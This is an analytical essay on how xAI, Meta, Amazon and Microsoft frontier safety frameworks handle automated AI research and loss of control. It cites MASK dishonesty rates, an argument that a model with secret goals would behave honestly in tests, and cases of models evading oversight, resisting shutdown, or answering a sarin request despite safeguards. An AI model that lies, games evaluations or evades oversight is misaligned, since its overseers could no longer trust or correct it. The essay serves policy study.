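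In the drafts, xAI had also proposed tests of what a model values. One would have measured the correlation between how much a model prefers an outcome and how much power over others that outcome gives it, with zero as an example limit. Others concerned the spread of AI systems similar to the model and the model's willingness to let people change its values. xAI dropped these tests from the August version and added one for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, without setting a limit for it.

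xAI did not hold itself strictly even to the lenient MASK limit. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model it released in August 2025, had a reported dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In the drafts, xAI had written that safeguards are adequate only if a model's results are within the stated thresholds. It removed that sentence in August and wrote that it would "balance various factors" when deciding on deployment. It kept a passage on how the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark reveals.

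MASK measures whether a model lies, so it can't detect whether a model could automate research. A perfectly honest model might still be able to do all of a company's research. Grok Code Fast 1, for example, is a coding model, the kind most likely to help with AI engineering, but its MASK score doesn't show how much of that work it could do. Honesty becomes more important once a company relies on models for research, because its staff have to trust what the models report about their experiments. MASK would therefore be a useful second test for a developer that already had a test of research ability.

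xAI gave a reason for not testing more directly. It called the exact scenarios of loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and pointed out that many of them assume hacking skills, which it tracks under malicious use. That is reasonable for a model that copies itself onto other servers or prevents its own shutdown. It does not help with a model that speeds up research with its developer's full approval, since such a model needs no hacking skills.

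### How far the new rules reach

xAI states that its December 2025 framework complies with the California act, and it quotes the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which a model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. Automated research is not among them. The act's concern with evading control probably explains one addition in December, a promise to review risks such as "oversight evasion" before the company uses a model extensively in-house.

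The EU Code had more influence on the June 2026 version. xAI takes its four risk domains from the Code: CBRN, offensive cyber, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft now tracks the same four, plus autonomy. The Code, as quoted by METR, links loss of control to models that create or improve other models, but xAI adopted the category without that link. xAI says it has developed scenarios for the most significant risks. One of them may involve AI research, but the framework does not include the scenarios.

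xAI's promise is broader in the new version. It will go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so the promise is no longer confined to deployment. But the MASK limit is gone, along with every other numerical limit, and xAI refers to "risk tiers" without setting them out. Outsiders can no longer check a published result against the framework, as they could with Grok Code Fast 1.

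The table compares the three companies' treatment of AI research.

| Company | Category | Highest threshold | Action it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2025) | Automated AI R&D | Replaces human researchers and fully automates the development of frontier models that pose severe risk | Report to senior leaders; no public deployment without adequate safeguards |
| Microsoft (2025 and 2026) | Advanced autonomy | Fully automates the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labour costs, with a major acceleration | Review, mitigations and the strictest security; a pause in development and deployment if mitigation falls short |
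| xAI (2025 and 2026) | None; loss of control is the closest | None for AI research; for loss of control, a MASK dishonesty rate below 50% in 2025 and no published figure in 2026 | None for AI research; for loss of control, a condition for deployment in 2025 and a general judgement of acceptable risk in 2026 |

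## What did SaferAI and other critics say, and do their objections hold?

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, objected that Meta's and xAI's frameworks both leave out automated AI research. Other critics mostly objected to related gaps, such as Meta's silence on AI agents or xAI's weak test for loss of control. SaferAI's objection largely holds, although it is more about the missing explanation for the omission than about the missing threshold. SaferAI's overall scores are a poor guide to whether a framework includes such a threshold or explains leaving it out.

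### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, based on everything the companies had made public. For the next round, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored only the frameworks, reasoning that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a report on one model may describe something the company did once. All six authors did the work at SaferAI. The study first appeared in December 2025. A later version mentions the framework Anthropic published in February 2026 but doesn't score it, and neither version covers Meta's April 2026 revision.

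The study has 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a company scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it addresses it with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Commitments worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will". The researchers score whether a company describes a process, and they acknowledge that a company could score well with a threshold set so high that nothing would trigger it.

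The scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the criteria come from a paper that adapts risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the study's authors also co-wrote that paper, so the benchmark is SaferAI's own view of good practice. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers publish their reasons and supporting quotations for every score, so readers can at least check them.

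### What SaferAI said about Meta and xAI

Two of the 65 criteria apply to the omission. One is whether a framework covers the main risks in the literature, which for SaferAI are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control (including autonomous AI R&D). The other is whether the company justifies what it leaves out, for instance by citing research, its own threat modelling or named outside experts.

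| Company | Covers known risks | Justifies exclusions | Overall score | AI research threshold in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 33% | Yes |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 18% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 18% | Yes |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 16% | No |

Stelling and colleagues found no justification for why Meta omitted AI R&D, or nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion and loss of control. They gave Meta 10% because Meta's four criteria for including a risk imply some reason for excluding others. But Meta never said which criterion each excluded risk failed.

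They considered the omission of AI research particularly notable because OpenAI has very similar criteria and does track it. This comparison is their best argument, because it showed in 2025 that such criteria don't rule out AI research, which Meta's own revision later confirmed. OpenAI even quantified its upper threshold. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

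The study lists the exclusion of automated AI R&D and persuasion "without justification" among the weaknesses of xAI's framework. xAI presumably scored higher than Meta on coverage because its framework included a loss-of-control category, which Meta's lacked at the time.

The scores are weak evidence of how well each company handles AI research. Amazon had a threshold for it and Meta did not, yet both got 25% for coverage. Amazon's 25% looks too low, because the researchers count nuclear and radiological risks as missing just after listing CBRN weapons among the risks Amazon covers. They also treat AI R&D as an example of loss of control in one place and as a separate risk in another. Each of the two criteria makes up only 5% of the overall score, so matching Google DeepMind's 75% for coverage would have raised Meta's total by 2.5 points. Meta came fourth of twelve largely because it published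 threat scenarios and described how it would respond to them, so its lead over Amazon and Microsoft is not evidence that it handled AI research better.

### Objections to other gaps

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) three days after Meta's own document appeared. The paper does not mention AI R&D. The Center complained that Meta considered only misuse. It also found Meta's failure to address how AI agents could lead to catastrophe strange, since experts expected agents to be a major trend that year.

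This objection is relevant to AI research because a framework limited to misuse has no obvious place for a model that does research for its own developer. But Meta could have met the objection without a threshold for AI research, for example by listing agents that copy themselves or resist being shut down.

The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta's wording left it unclear whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario if another model, or a small group of experts, could do the same. The Center added that a model had to have all the enabling capabilities to exceed a threshold, so one that helped with a single important step would not count. That is only partly right, because such a model could still reach Meta's high level, although Meta might never have given it the deeper tests if it lacked any of the capabilities. These faults would have weakened a threshold for AI research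 if Meta had written one, but they don't show that it needed one.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, mainly criticizes xAI's use of the MASK honesty benchmark to judge loss of control. He argues that a model with secret goals would behave honestly in tests so that people would trust and deploy it. He also points out that a 50% limit on lying is laxer than it sounds, since evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

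Stein-Perlman mentions AI R&D only briefly, in an appendix on xAI's tests of Grok 4. He notes there that xAI "doesn't say anything" about it, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do try to evaluate it. He didn't object to the framework's lack of a threshold, and the plan to assess AI use inside the company was one of the few things he liked in it. xAI dropped the line about those figures in June 2026.

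The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, compared the companies' thresholds with the EU Code of Practice. It recorded thresholds for AI R&D at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It described Meta's three risk levels and xAI's two numerical limits but did not mention that neither company had a threshold for AI research. It criticized xAI's limits for having no connection to any threat scenario or safeguard.

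### Whether a threshold makes a difference

The most serious objection to the omission is that a company won't test for a capability it hasn't listed, or act on the results if it does. These companies' records give this some support. Amazon had a threshold for automated AI research, tested Nova Premier against it and published the results with METR's review. Meta published its AI research results for Muse Spark three weeks after adding its threshold, and ran further tests when Muse Spark 1.1 passed the first checkpoint. xAI had no threshold and, as AI Lab Watch noted, reported nothing on AI research for Grok 4. This is only a handful of cases, and a company that cares about the risk is more likely both to set a threshold and to run the tests. But Meta's further tests look like a direct result of having a threshold.

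California's Senate Bill 53 gives the objection more weight. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can hardly be fined for breaking a commitment on AI research that it never made, so the law also gives companies a reason to promise less.

But a threshold doesn't guarantee action. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its lower threshold for AI research and referred only to "historical rates". In February 2026, Anthropic, which had thresholds for AI research, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained why at length.

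How much the omission matters therefore depends partly on what frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between a framework that helps a company learn to manage risk and one that lets outsiders hold it to account. A company that is still learning can add a risk later, as Meta did, but until it does, outsiders have no commitment on that risk to check. They find that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn, but lawmakers now rely on them for accountability.

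### Should companies concentrate on demonstrable harms?

Meta's stated preference for urgent outcomes over theoretical risks is a reasonable defence in principle, since safety teams have limited time. Cohere made the argument more explicitly. It excluded risks from autonomy and self-replication, saying that studies of their likelihood were "limited in their methodological maturity" and often lacked clear threat models. SaferAI gave Cohere 10% for justifying exclusions, the same score as Meta, and complained that Cohere didn't say what would change its mind. That is fair, but Cohere's explanation is still more useful than Meta's silence, because critics can respond to it.

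One answer is that research ability is easier to demonstrate than the harm it might cause. Amazon could test whether Nova Premier was able to repair a damaged language model, and it failed, but nobody can stage a loss of control to measure how likely one is. A company can set a threshold for research ability even if it is unsure what would happen once a model crossed it. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries learned from a series of accidents, which is a poor method if the first accident may be irreversible.

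Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure, so it is less reliable than an outside measurement. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues concluded the same month that the feedback loops in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

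These findings are compatible. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, people would still have to do the other 74%, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. On the same generous assumption, AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed. Research also has to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish, and faster coding doesn't shorten those waits.

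Meta was probably right in February 2025 that automated research was not an urgent danger. A year later, Claude still led less than 1% of the research at one leading developer. But that share then rose to about a quarter in six months, while Meta took fourteen months to revise its framework. A company that waits for automated research to be demonstrated before writing a threshold for it may therefore finish too late.

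Meta's best defence is that it had a procedure for adding risks. It promised periodic workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes, and said it might add new risk domains. SaferAI gave Meta 75% for how it incorporates new risks, the highest score of the twelve. But Meta set no interval for the workshops, so outsiders couldn't tell when it would reconsider AI research.

### Does it matter less for a developer behind the frontier?

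A weaker model can automate less research, so a developer with weaker models will probably cross a threshold later. Meta's results for Muse Spark 1.1 support this.

However, it is an awkward defence of the 2025 omissions, because Stelling and colleagues counted Meta and xAI among the five companies with the most capable models. Amazon and Microsoft, which did have a threshold, were outside that group. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one reason companies outside the top five sometimes make stronger promises is that they face less pressure to carry them out. Amazon's promise required little of it while its models couldn't produce a working repair. By the same reasoning, a threshold would have required little of Meta if its models were far behind.

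Being behind competitors also doesn't protect a company from the danger Meta described in 2026, of new capabilities emerging faster than it can test for them. That danger depends on how fast the company's own research moves compared with its safety testing. A company a year behind the leaders could automate its research to catch up, and then move too fast for its safety team to keep up.

### Would tests for weapons and cyberattacks catch the harm?

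Tests for weapons and cyberattacks can stand in for a threshold on AI research only if companies run them often. SaferAI gave Meta and xAI 0% for evaluation frequency because neither had committed to repeating its tests at set intervals or after set increases in computing power. Meta did test models throughout training, but without a schedule, outsiders had no assurance that it would test more often if research sped up.

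Theft is a harder case. Google DeepMind recommended stronger security for models that can do AI research because a thief could use one to build "yet more powerful models". The stolen model might contain no useful information about nerve agents and so pass every chemical weapons test. The thief could then use it to develop a model that has this information and lacks the original developer's safeguards.

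There was also reason to doubt the safeguards xAI would have to rely on. AI Lab Watch reported that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions to make sarin after xAI claimed to have safeguards against such requests. The model later refused, but Stein-Perlman thought the new protections would probably not stop a persistent user.
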